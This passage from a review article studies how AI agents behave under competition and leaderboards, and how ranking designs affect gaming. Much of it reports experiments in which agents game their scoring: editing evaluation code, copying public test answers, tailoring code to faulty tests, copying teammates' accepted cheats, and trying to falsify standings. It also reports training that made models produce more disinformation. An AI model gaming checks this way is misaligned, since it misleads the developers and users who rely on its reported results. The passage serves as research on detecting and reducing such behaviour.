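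In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Claude Sonnet 5 did so only 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but GPT-5.4-nano's choices had no strong predictor, despite the similar average. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high, so its position could have little effect on its choices.

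Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five agents, using two small models. The table shows how often the agents played unsafe in each position. For the second row, the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks.

| Model and instructions | Leading or tied for first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
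| GPT-5-nano, risk-taking executive | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano seems to take more risks when it is behind, as people do, but adding a description of the executive reverses the pattern. Neither result shows that an agent's position caused its choice. Unsafe play moves an agent forward, so agents that often play unsafe tend to become leaders, which could explain the reversal. The pattern in the first row could also arise even if position had no effect on choices. When every agent plays safe, they all stay tied for first and count as leaders, so last-place agents come only from races in which at least one agent took risks.

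The description had a much larger effect than position. Across the models tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most daring one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitude to risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

An agent may also misunderstand its position. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models compared with people didn't take this test, and might do better.

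### A tournament for karma

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament in which ten agents, each using a different model, could see one another's scores. In each round, an agent read about a real event, then chose a meme and an online community to post it in. Popular posts earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, for example because they dehumanised a group or presented a fabricated claim as fact, and the instructions warned that moderators might remove them.

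Agents with above-median karma picked harmful memes 37.2% of the time, and those below the median did so 37.8% of the time. If falling behind made agents less scrupulous, the second figure should have been clearly higher.

However, these figures are hard to reconcile with the final standings, where the ten agents' rates of harmful picks average 46%. The comparison by position must therefore give some agents more weight than others. The bottom five finishers averaged 63% and the top five 29%, which suggests that harmful picks lowered an agent's rank. The tournament can't separate that effect from any effect of rank on an agent's choices.

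A controlled experiment in the same paper shows more clearly what does change behaviour. Three models, each playing alone, faced the same 33 events under different instructions.

| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful picks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to maximise karma aggressively | −2.0 points | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Raise the karma target from 25,000 to 50,000 | −1.0 points | −10.2 to 8.2 |
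| Remove the agent from the simulation if it misses 50,000 | +9.2 points | 1.0 to 17.3 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect. A league that expelled its lowest-ranked agents might therefore change agents' behaviour more than a table that only displayed ranks. But the experiment's rule used a fixed target, which an agent could meet or miss regardless of how its rivals performed.

Harmful memes were also a poor way to survive. A post that stayed up earned six times its base value in karma, while a removed one lost four times that value. With a 30% chance of removal, a harmful post was worth

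$$0.7 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 4 = 3$$

times its base value on average, half as much as a harmless post with the same base value. The agents were therefore not making a shrewd sacrifice of ethics for rank.

Concern for their own survival does not seem to explain the choices either. When the same three models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, harmful picks rose by another 9 points on average. Text about elimination can apparently change a model's choices even when someone else would bear the consequences.

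### From games to real work

An agent's choices in a game may be a poor guide to how well it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The choices were consistent enough to predict about 94% of further ones. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated texts. The instructions described these tasks as competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

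The models didn't write better when an outcome they preferred was at stake, which suggests that their preferences didn't motivate them. AI judges that couldn't see the prize favoured the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could produce better work, because when the team instead added a plain appeal to do well, the judges favoured that entry 76.8% of the time.

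The experiment didn't offer a higher rank as a prize, so rank might still motivate a model. But the results weaken the case for taking a model's statements about rivalry at face value. In the envy study, models' average ratings of their distress at being outperformed ranged from 4.7 to 6.7 out of 7, depending on the pair of models. Such ratings may not predict how hard a model tries on its next task.

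Small changes to the instructions can also turn a competitive agent into a cooperative one. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents bid for shares of a resource. Two equal agents try to outbid each other until each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If each bid 0.1 instead, they would get the same shares and earn 0.9 each. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled on the competitive outcome. Others moved towards low bids, but their instructions explained why low bids would help everyone and how to signal a wish to cooperate.

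Even if a bad rank made an agent work longer, its results might not improve. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before they answer. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher settings led coding agents to check their work more and look up existing fixes more often, but neither habit reliably improved the outcome. When the researchers corrected the test environment, all eight models solved fewer problems at their highest setting, so part of the apparent benefit of effort may have come from looking up existing fixes.

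The games are weak evidence about ordinary benchmark runs because they show the agent rivals and scores, and an ordinary run shows neither. They would be more relevant to an agent that could look up the leaderboard or whose instructions mentioned its rank.

No published study seems to have compared how much effort AI agents put into an unranked task when they see a combined ranking and when they see separate ones. An experiment could give each agent one token budget for two ranked tasks and one unranked task. It would randomly show agents no rank, an overall rank or a rank on each ranked task, and would also assign the ranks at random. It would then compare how many tokens the agents spent on the unranked task and how judges rated that work, since *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) already measures effort by response length and judges' ratings.

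### Training on answers that win

Training can make an agent more competitive without giving it any information about its rank. In one common method, GRPO, a model writes $K$ answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward $r_k$. The method then makes an answer more or less likely according to

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j r_j$$

which is the answer's lead over the group average.

This looks like a contest, but usually isn't one. If a marking scheme scores each answer separately, one answer can't affect another's reward, and subtracting the average only reduces random variation in the training. Things change when the reward depends on the rest of the group, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. On average, training then favours answers according to

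$$\text{own reward} - \frac{1}{K-1} \times \text{total reward of the other answers}$$

Taking a point from another answer is worth as much as gaining one when the group has two answers, and a seventh as much when it has eight.

When an answer's reward is based on the share of rival answers in its group that it beats, the average reward is always the same, however good the answers are. The method still trains the model to write answers that beat the others. If the judge favors confident mistakes, the model can learn to make them without any change in its average reward.

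Gao and colleagues tested a related reward meant to make a model's answers match the spread of human opinion on survey questions. With two answers per group, the model instead learned to give the most popular answer almost every time. Its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, which gave each answer credit for its effect on the whole group, lowered the error to 0.08.

Training can also produce something like discouragement. Suppose an answer earns 1 for beating an outside rival and 0 for losing. If the model has a 2% chance of winning with each of eight answers, all eight lose 85% of the time. Every score then equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from that question. If its chance is 50%, this happens less than 1% of the time. Like the people and firms in the contest models, such an agent improves most readily when the competition is close, although it doesn't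 decide to give up when it is far behind.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what models learn when trained on messages that win over an audience. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between two messages. One method trained the model on the more popular message, and another also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

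The trained models usually won more often than the untrained ones, with win rates between 50.1% and 57.5%. They also tended to become less truthful. The table shows the share of messages that an AI checker flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Also trained on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False product claims | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| False product claims | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
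| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Election disinformation | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media disinformation | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. The prompt included an instruction to stay truthful, but it didn't fully offset the training.

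The percentages in the paper's abstract make the trade-off look more regular than it is. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more election disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, which was trained by a different method. Some large relative increases are small in absolute terms. The 57% rise in Qwen's false product claims amounts to about five more messages out of 1,024, and that model's sales win rate barely changed. El and Zou repeated the checking three times, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

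In a test of Llama's sales pitches, human raters preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This supports the simulated audience as a guide to what sells, but the test didn't measure whether false claims caused the raters' preference.

When El and Zou used an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, some of the harm disappeared. False product claims still rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. What a model learns from winning evidently depends on the audience that picks the winning messages. The main comparison was with untrained models, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so part of the change may come from the extra training itself.

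Later studies of related settings have had mixed results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that bargaining agents that pursued their own gain more strongly also deceived more, including agents trained by reinforcement learning without a reward for deception. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of GRPO, which may have been too few to show an effect. In the same study, training aimed at honesty made the model lie less often.

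Lying more doesn't always help an agent win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), strong models without extended reasoning competed for contracts. They won 66% of the time when their instructions allowed deception and 80% when the instructions didn't mention it, although they lied less in the second case. Training an agent on wins should encourage deception only where deception helps it win, which depends heavily on how easily its judges can catch a lie.

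## Do agents cheat more when they can see the score?

Agents probably do cheat more when they can see the score, but no published experiment has isolated the effect. Agents that could see a score usually also had access to the answers, a user who kept asking for more, or a faulty test to pass. Some experiments change one of these factors at a time, which partly separates their effects.

### What an agent can do that a person usually can't

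Unlike a person sitting an exam, an AI agent may be able to read or even change the code that scores it, because the two often run on the same computer system.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how often agents change the code that evaluates them. They asked two small open models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5, to improve programs that make predictions from financial records, images or text. The agents edited the evaluation code in about half of the runs. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of that code that the agents couldn't reach, the edits no longer affected the score.

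The study counts any edit to the evaluation code as attempted tampering, including clumsy or innocent ones. Each model ran in two agent designs, so a tampering rate of one half could mean that one design nearly always edited the code and the other hardly ever did. Both models are far weaker than the agents that compete on leaderboards in 2026.

Agents can also retry with little effort. If an agent submits 50 sets of random guesses on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, its best score will be about 61%, although its true accuracy is 50%. A lab with many variants benefits from the same luck, but a single agent can get it in one session.

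An agent that finds a shortcut can leave it in a shared file, where hundreds of copies of the same model may read it.

People can cheat on such tests too, but they seem to do it much less. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares AI agents with human testers who earned more for higher scores. METR, which evaluates AI models, knew of only one case of a person cheating the way the agents did. METR notes that people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did this.

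### Chasing a public score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a common way of working with coding agents, in which the user looks at the score but not the code. They began with one prediction task based on census data. The agent had 600 training examples and a public test of 200 examples with the answers attached. Another 200 examples stayed hidden. After each round, a simulated user told the agent its public score and asked for a better one.

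GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did this five times. In all ten runs, the agent used the public answers as a shortcut and reached 100% on the public test. Accuracy on the hidden examples averaged about 81%.

The main experiment covered 34 tasks from Kaggle competitions, using tables, text or images. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for up to 30 rounds, for a total of 1,326 runs. An AI judge read the code, and a run counted as exploitative if the agent used the public answers as a shortcut in at least one round. A hidden test showed whether the gains were real. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect public score and a hidden score of zero. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of the rounds they checked, and it missed cheating more often than it raised a false alarm.

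The agents cheated in 403 runs (30%), and at least once on every task. The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates by model family fit 403 better. The rates for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Codex and the last row of the table follow from the totals and group averages.

| Model | Share of runs with exploitation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% |
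| Five Claude models | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 and three Llama models | 4% |

Some of this cheating may come from misunderstanding. The standard instructions told agents that the public test included answers but didn't forbid using them. In most of their exploitative rounds, the Claude models trained on the public answers, which an agent could mistake for a sensible use of extra data. The GPT models mostly copied the answers directly into their predictions, which is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

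Chen and colleagues tested how the wording of the instructions affected the agents by running four agents on three tasks, once with each version. All 12 runs with the standard instructions were exploitative. Nine were exploitative when the instructions described the public examples as a held-out test, and one was when the instructions explicitly prohibited using the answers.

The same four agents and three tasks also served to test pressure from the user.

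| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average first exploitative round |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 3 of 12 | 19.7 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.2 |
| Demanding (standard) | 9 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.2 |

Agents cheated earlier as the user applied more pressure, but this trend reversed when the user became abusive. With 12 runs in each row, the reversal could easily be chance.

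The agents saw their public score in every version of the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that pressure and wording affect cheating when a score is visible, but not how often the same agents would have cheated without seeing one.

Agents also cheat without a demanding user. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) told seven agents to raise a public score and then left them alone. Each of the three prediction tasks contained a shortcut that worked on the public test but not on hidden data. The agents used the shortcut in 57% of runs.

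A warning helped much less in BaitBench than in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. It lowered the rate from 60% to 54%, and most of the drop came from GPT-5.4. The warning may have helped less because agents in the earlier experiment only had to leave a column of answers alone. In BaitBench, the shortcut was a pattern in the data that the agents had to model, so avoiding it took more care.

### The score itself, or knowing what counts

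The best experiment would give agents the same task, instructions and access to answers, and show the score to a random half of them. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, but two other comparisons come close.

METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and about 30% of runs on another, where it could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this access made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. But the tasks in the second set were also harder and used different supporting software, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from seeing the scoring code.

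*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Its coding problems come from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark in which one test is wrong, so every correct program fails it. An agent can pass only by breaking an explicit rule against tailoring its code to the tests. An honest agent can submit a correct program that fails, or stop and report the problem.

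Agents in teams cheated in 33% of cases in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, compared with 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When their instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

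Both groups could run the tests and see the results, but only one group knew that a pass would count as success. This suggests that telling an agent how it will be scored can encourage cheating even if the agent never sees a leaderboard.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In the later rounds of Vaid's experiments, agents could read their teammates' code in a shared record, which usually marked it as accepted or rejected. The next table combines three of these experiments, all using the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

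| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| A teammate's cheat, no label and no sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat marked accepted, no sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| A teammate's cheat without a label, plus the sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A teammate's cheat marked accepted, plus the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

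Most of the increase comes from seeing a method that works. Official approval adds about 30 more percentage points, but the exact split is uncertain because the rows come from different experiments.

Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating after they saw it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected code still cheated. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, leaving 20% of agents cheating, but 82% cheated after the same warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

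The habit partly carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

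*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on small open models could pass cheating on to stronger closed models. Cheating could also lead a system to send more tasks to the agents that cheat. Leaderboards can have a similar effect on a larger scale, because users who choose the top-ranked model may be choosing one that cheated.

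Agents taking an ordinary benchmark usually work separately, so they can't copy each other in this way. They could if a leaderboard published the code of successful entries and later agents could read it.

### Which agents cheat most?

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agents on ten kinds of work, including mathematical research, office work and board games. In nine of the ten, the agent could find a way to cheat, such as a path to someone else's answer. The team counted an attempt to use it as cheating, but not merely finding it. The tenth measured how far an agent shifted its forecasts towards the user's opinion. The overall rate gives all ten equal weight.

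| Agent | Overall | Mathematics | Software | Drawing contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 0% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 5% | 100% |
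| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% | 100% |

How often an agent cheats on one kind of work does not reliably predict how often it cheats on another. GPT-6 Sol never cheated on software but cheated in 95% of the mathematics runs. The overall column, like other combined scores, does not show such differences.

The rates are also high partly because honest work often couldn't succeed. In the writing task, for example, the checker passed only text that matched another candidate's. In a puzzle that asked for the number of jigsaw pieces, the checker rejected the correct count. Phan and colleagues made success look possible, so the agents had no obvious reason to think the task was broken, but for many of them the checker kept rejecting honest answers. The benchmark therefore measures what agents do after repeated failure, which is probably worse than what they usually do.

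The software around a model can affect cheating as much as the model itself. Averaged over nine kinds of work, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of runs with its developer's agent software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative. But in BaitBench, changing the software made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The order of models by cheating rate also differs between tests. In the Kaggle tasks, GPT-5.4 cheated in 97% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can't have averaged more than 68%. In BaitBench, those two Claude models averaged 73% and GPT-5.4 averaged 50%.

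More capable models tend to cheat more. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between an agent's performance on the hidden tests and its exploitation rate in the first five rounds. *ImpossibleBench* reports the same general pattern. In CheatBench, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer agents did, and acted on a smaller share of those they found. Newer agents' greater skill at exploring a computer system explains why they found more clues, but not why they acted on a larger share of them.

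But newer models don't always cheat more. Across the nine kinds of work with a planted opportunity to cheat, Claude Opus 5 cheated 49% of the time and the later Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. It probably wasn't too weak to cheat, since it recognised the fault each time. A difference in training is more plausible, though neither study could examine how Anthropic trained it.

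### Scores are common in these studies, ranks are rare

An agent that sees its rank, not just its score, can also tell whether others are ahead. Only one of the tasks in these studies displayed a rank.

| Study | What the agent could see | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Public score | Pressure and wording |
| Prasad and colleagues | Public score | A warning |
| Atinafu and Cohen | Score and scoring code | Protection of the scoring code |
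| METR | Scoring code, on some tasks | Wording, on one task |
| Vaid | Test results, often accepted or rejected labels | Labels, teammates' work, warnings |
| Phan and colleagues | Mostly pass or fail, a rank in the drawing contest | Wording and agent software |

In CheatBench's drawing contest, agents could submit pictures as often as they liked. After each submission, they saw a fake live leaderboard that ranked every valid entry sixth, behind five invented rivals. An agent counted as cheating if it looked at the hidden marking criteria or tried to falsify the standings.

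The nine agents cheated in 54% of cases on average in the drawing contest, compared with 63% across the other eight kinds of work that offered a planted opportunity to cheat. This suggests that a bad rank doesn't strongly encourage cheating, but the evidence is weak. Drawing differs from factoring numbers or designing proteins in many ways besides the visible ranking, and some of the other tasks also mentioned a final ranking without showing one. Every agent was in sixth place, so the contest can't show whether an agent in first place would have cheated less.

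When the researchers added the words "Don't cheat!" to the drawing task, the cheating rate fell from 90% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 100% to zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the table still showed both models in sixth place. This suggests that the task's wording matters more than the table.

### What a high score can hide

Many popular benchmarks have weaknesses that agents can exploit. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran an automated scanning agent on eight major agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. According to daily.dev, the agent achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

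*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes a similar audit, also from Berkeley, of ten benchmarks. The auditing system got near-perfect scores on nine of them and found 219 flaws. In some benchmarks, an agent could find the answers. Others relied on results that the agent could alter, or had scoring rules so loose that an empty attempt could pass.

The audits show how an agent could cheat, but not whether the models on the leaderboards did. They used a system built to look for weaknesses, while a developer's agent normally tries to do the task. There are real cases, though, such as IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model described in the same paper. Its reported score on SWE-bench was 81.4%, but it had found roughly a quarter of its correct answers in the projects' records of past fixes. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, or higher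 if it could have solved some of those problems without looking them up.

Other evaluators have seen similar behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking one website that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered the models' performance by about 15%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five frontier models tried to get around the rules in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skills.

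Badly designed tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) checked 168 benchmarks and found serious faults, such as incorrect answer keys, in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the models' ranking.

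Agents may cheat more when a task looks impossible. In one chess test, agents had access to a strong chess program that they weren't supposed to use. The original instructions asked them to show they could beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do on its own. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to make the test about playing "other players", GPT-6 Astra's rate of cheating fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. The problems in Vaid's experiments were impossible to pass honestly, so agents might cheat less on solvable ones. But agents also cheated on the Kaggle tasks and two of the three BaitBench tasks, all of which allowed honest progress.

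How much a shortcut harms a ranking depends on how the ranking combines tasks. When agents are ranked by mean score, taking a shortcut on one task or memorising one test can lift an agent past its rivals overall. In per-task rankings, the shortcut puts the agent at or near the top of one table and leaves the others unchanged, but anyone who relies on the affected table may choose an agent that can't do the task.

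## Which ranking designs reduce gaming?

A developer has little reason to game a ranking if moving up a place takes more effort than it is worth. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) use this idea to analyse tune-before-test, a protocol in which the evaluator gives every model the same task-specific training before scoring it. The protocol is meant to address training on the test task, and comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who argue that one family of models can look better than another simply because its developer trained it more on the kind of question in the test.

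### Why ordinary leaderboards don't settle

In the game that Chen and colleagues analyse, the benchmark's designer moves first and chooses an amount of tuning, $\Delta$, that every model will get. On an ordinary leaderboard, $\Delta$ is zero. Each developer then decides how much extra training, $e_i$, to do for that benchmark. A model with underlying quality $\theta_i$ gets the score $v(\theta_i, \Delta + e_i)$, and its developer's payoff is

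$$R_{\text{rank}} - c(e_i)$$

where $R_{\text{rank}}$ is the value of the place it reaches and $c$ is the cost of the extra training. Developers know how good each other's models are, but the designer doesn't.

A stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is one in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. Chen and colleagues prove that the game has at most one such outcome, and that no developer does any extra training in it. A stronger model needs less extra training to reach any given score, so in a stable outcome the models must rank in order of quality. The developer in last place then gains nothing from extra training and drops it. The next developer up can now stay ahead without extra training, so it drops its own, and so on up to the leader.

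This outcome is stable only if overtaking never pays. If $o_r$ is the extra training that the model in place $r$ needs to pass the one above it, the condition is

$$c(o_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r \quad \text{for every place } r$$

If the condition fails for even one place in the ranking, the game has no stable outcome. The condition is likely to fail on many current benchmarks, because the top models' scores are so close that a little training can change their order. Developers then have a constant incentive to overtake one another, and the ranking partly reflects who trained for the test most recently.

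The proof covers only developers that each choose a fixed amount of training. Colonel Blotto also has no stable outcome when players choose fixed plans, but it does have one when they vary their choices at random, and the same may be true here. Even then, the ranking would be unreliable, because a weaker model could sometimes come first.

Tuning makes it harder for a developer to overtake a rival because each extra step of training helps less than the last. With enough tuning, overtaking is no longer worth the extra training. The game then has a single stable outcome, in which developers do no extra training and the ranking matches quality.

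### How much tuning is enough?

Chen and colleagues tried this with five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples and fitted curves to the results. From these curves, they estimated that 18 extra steps would be enough to change the order of the models without tuning, compared with at least 384,668 after every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps.

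That second number comes from extending the curves to more than 100 times the longest training the team ran, so it shows only that overtaking requires far more training. The five models also differ greatly in size. Rival developers' best models are usually closer in quality, so an evaluator would probably need more tuning to separate them.

The effect also depends on how fast each model learns from the tuning. If two models have the same lowest and highest possible scores, the fitted formula implies that overtaking takes

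$$o(\Delta) = (1+o_0)(1+\Delta)^{b_s/b_w} - (1+\Delta)$$

extra steps, where $o_0$ is the number needed without tuning and $b_s$ and $b_w$ are the learning rates of the stronger and weaker model. For the pair that was hardest to stabilise, the team estimates that $o_0$ is 13.7 and that the weaker model learns a third as fast. Suppose a higher place is worth 1,000 steps of training.

| Weaker model's learning rate, compared with the stronger model's | Tuning needed before overtaking costs 1,000 steps |
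|---|---|
| One third | about 3 steps |
| Equal | 72 steps |
| Twice as fast | no amount is enough, and the order reverses after about 215 steps |

The paper's approximation gives about 4 steps for the first row. It rules out the last row because it assumes that catching up is never easier for a weaker model at higher scores. The Qwen models fit that assumption, but models from different developers may not. If a model starts lower and learns faster, tune-before-test will eventually rank it first. That ranking suits a company that plans to train the model on its own data, but not someone who will use it without further training.

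### Is there one underlying quality?

In the theory, each model has a single quality on each benchmark. That quality can combine several abilities in a mix that differs between benchmarks, so each per-task ranking could have its own correct order. But if performance on every task depends on one general ability, the rankings should agree once all models are equally prepared.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that benchmarks agree much more on how models rank when every model is first tuned for each benchmark. They tuned 61 open models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before tuning and about 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores.

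Much of the disagreement between per-task rankings may therefore come from uneven preparation. If so, tuning would also make combined rankings more stable, because the choice of weights would matter less.

However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such large differences in size can easily hide differences in speciality. Those specialities would matter more among similar models. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept eight separate skills when they analysed how 48 AI systems answered the questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of academic tests. The two results are compatible because Truong and colleagues analysed single questions and did not tune the systems first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions in ordinary scores may come from earlier task-specific training. Tuning a group of leading models would show whether the eight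 skills remain.

The evaluator's choice of training data can also change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from different collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. Some benchmarks have no training data, and MMLU's training data consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, although the test covers academic knowledge.

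Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with an answer, from which the model learns the format by reinforcement learning. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and gets a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often. The choice of example changed scores by less than 1%. In published results, models tuned for mathematics led their base models by 27 points on average, but almost all of that lead disappeared after this training. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage, so equal practice doesn't make all models score the same.

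### Closed models and AI agents

Tune-before-test requires the evaluator to train every model it ranks, which is difficult when a developer keeps its model's weights private. The developer would have to share the weights, offer a training service or do the tuning itself. In the last case, the evaluator would have to trust the developer not to do extra tuning, even though it has a reason to. The evidence so far comes from open models, but many of the highest-ranked models are closed.

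An evaluator can give closed and open models the same instructions. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on analyzing brain scans, with and without a written protocol for the analysis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the protocol raised the average score of the closed models by 0.09 and that of the open models by 0.38. The gap between the best closed and the best open model shrank from 0.291 to 0.149, and a different open model ranked first among the open models.

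This was not a test of gaming, and a detailed protocol may complete part of the task that the benchmark should measure. The best closed model scored 0.994 with the protocol, so it had almost no room to improve. Equal instructions are easy to provide and work with any model, but they can't show how much of a model's lead came from preparation.

AI agents differ in more than their training. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that the information in the instructions affected the scores of two open models most, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to how long it could run. Tuning the models equally would not remove these differences. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes that entrants declare how they set up their agents, such as how an agent plans and checks its work. It cites an experiment in which changing only how the software organised the agent's work raised the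 pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%.

Tuning also does not address contamination or reward hacking. A model that has memorised the answers can still reproduce them after tuning, and an agent that can read the answer file can still copy from it.

### Tests that developers can't predict

Tune-before-test also gives developers no reason to work on unmeasured tasks. Optimal weights can't directly give them one either, because an evaluator can only weight tasks it can test. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator may be able to influence work on other tasks by keeping its choice of tests secret.

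In their game, the evaluator and the developer each know about some of the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator draws the test. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list in advance, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator keeps the draw secret, the developer prepares for any task it thinks might come up, possibly including some the evaluator has no test for.

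Suppose three tasks matter equally, but the evaluator can test only the first two. The developer can divide its effort among the three tasks, but the squares of the model's skill levels must add up to 1. The model's score on each task equals its skill level at that task.

| What the developer expects | Skill on tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
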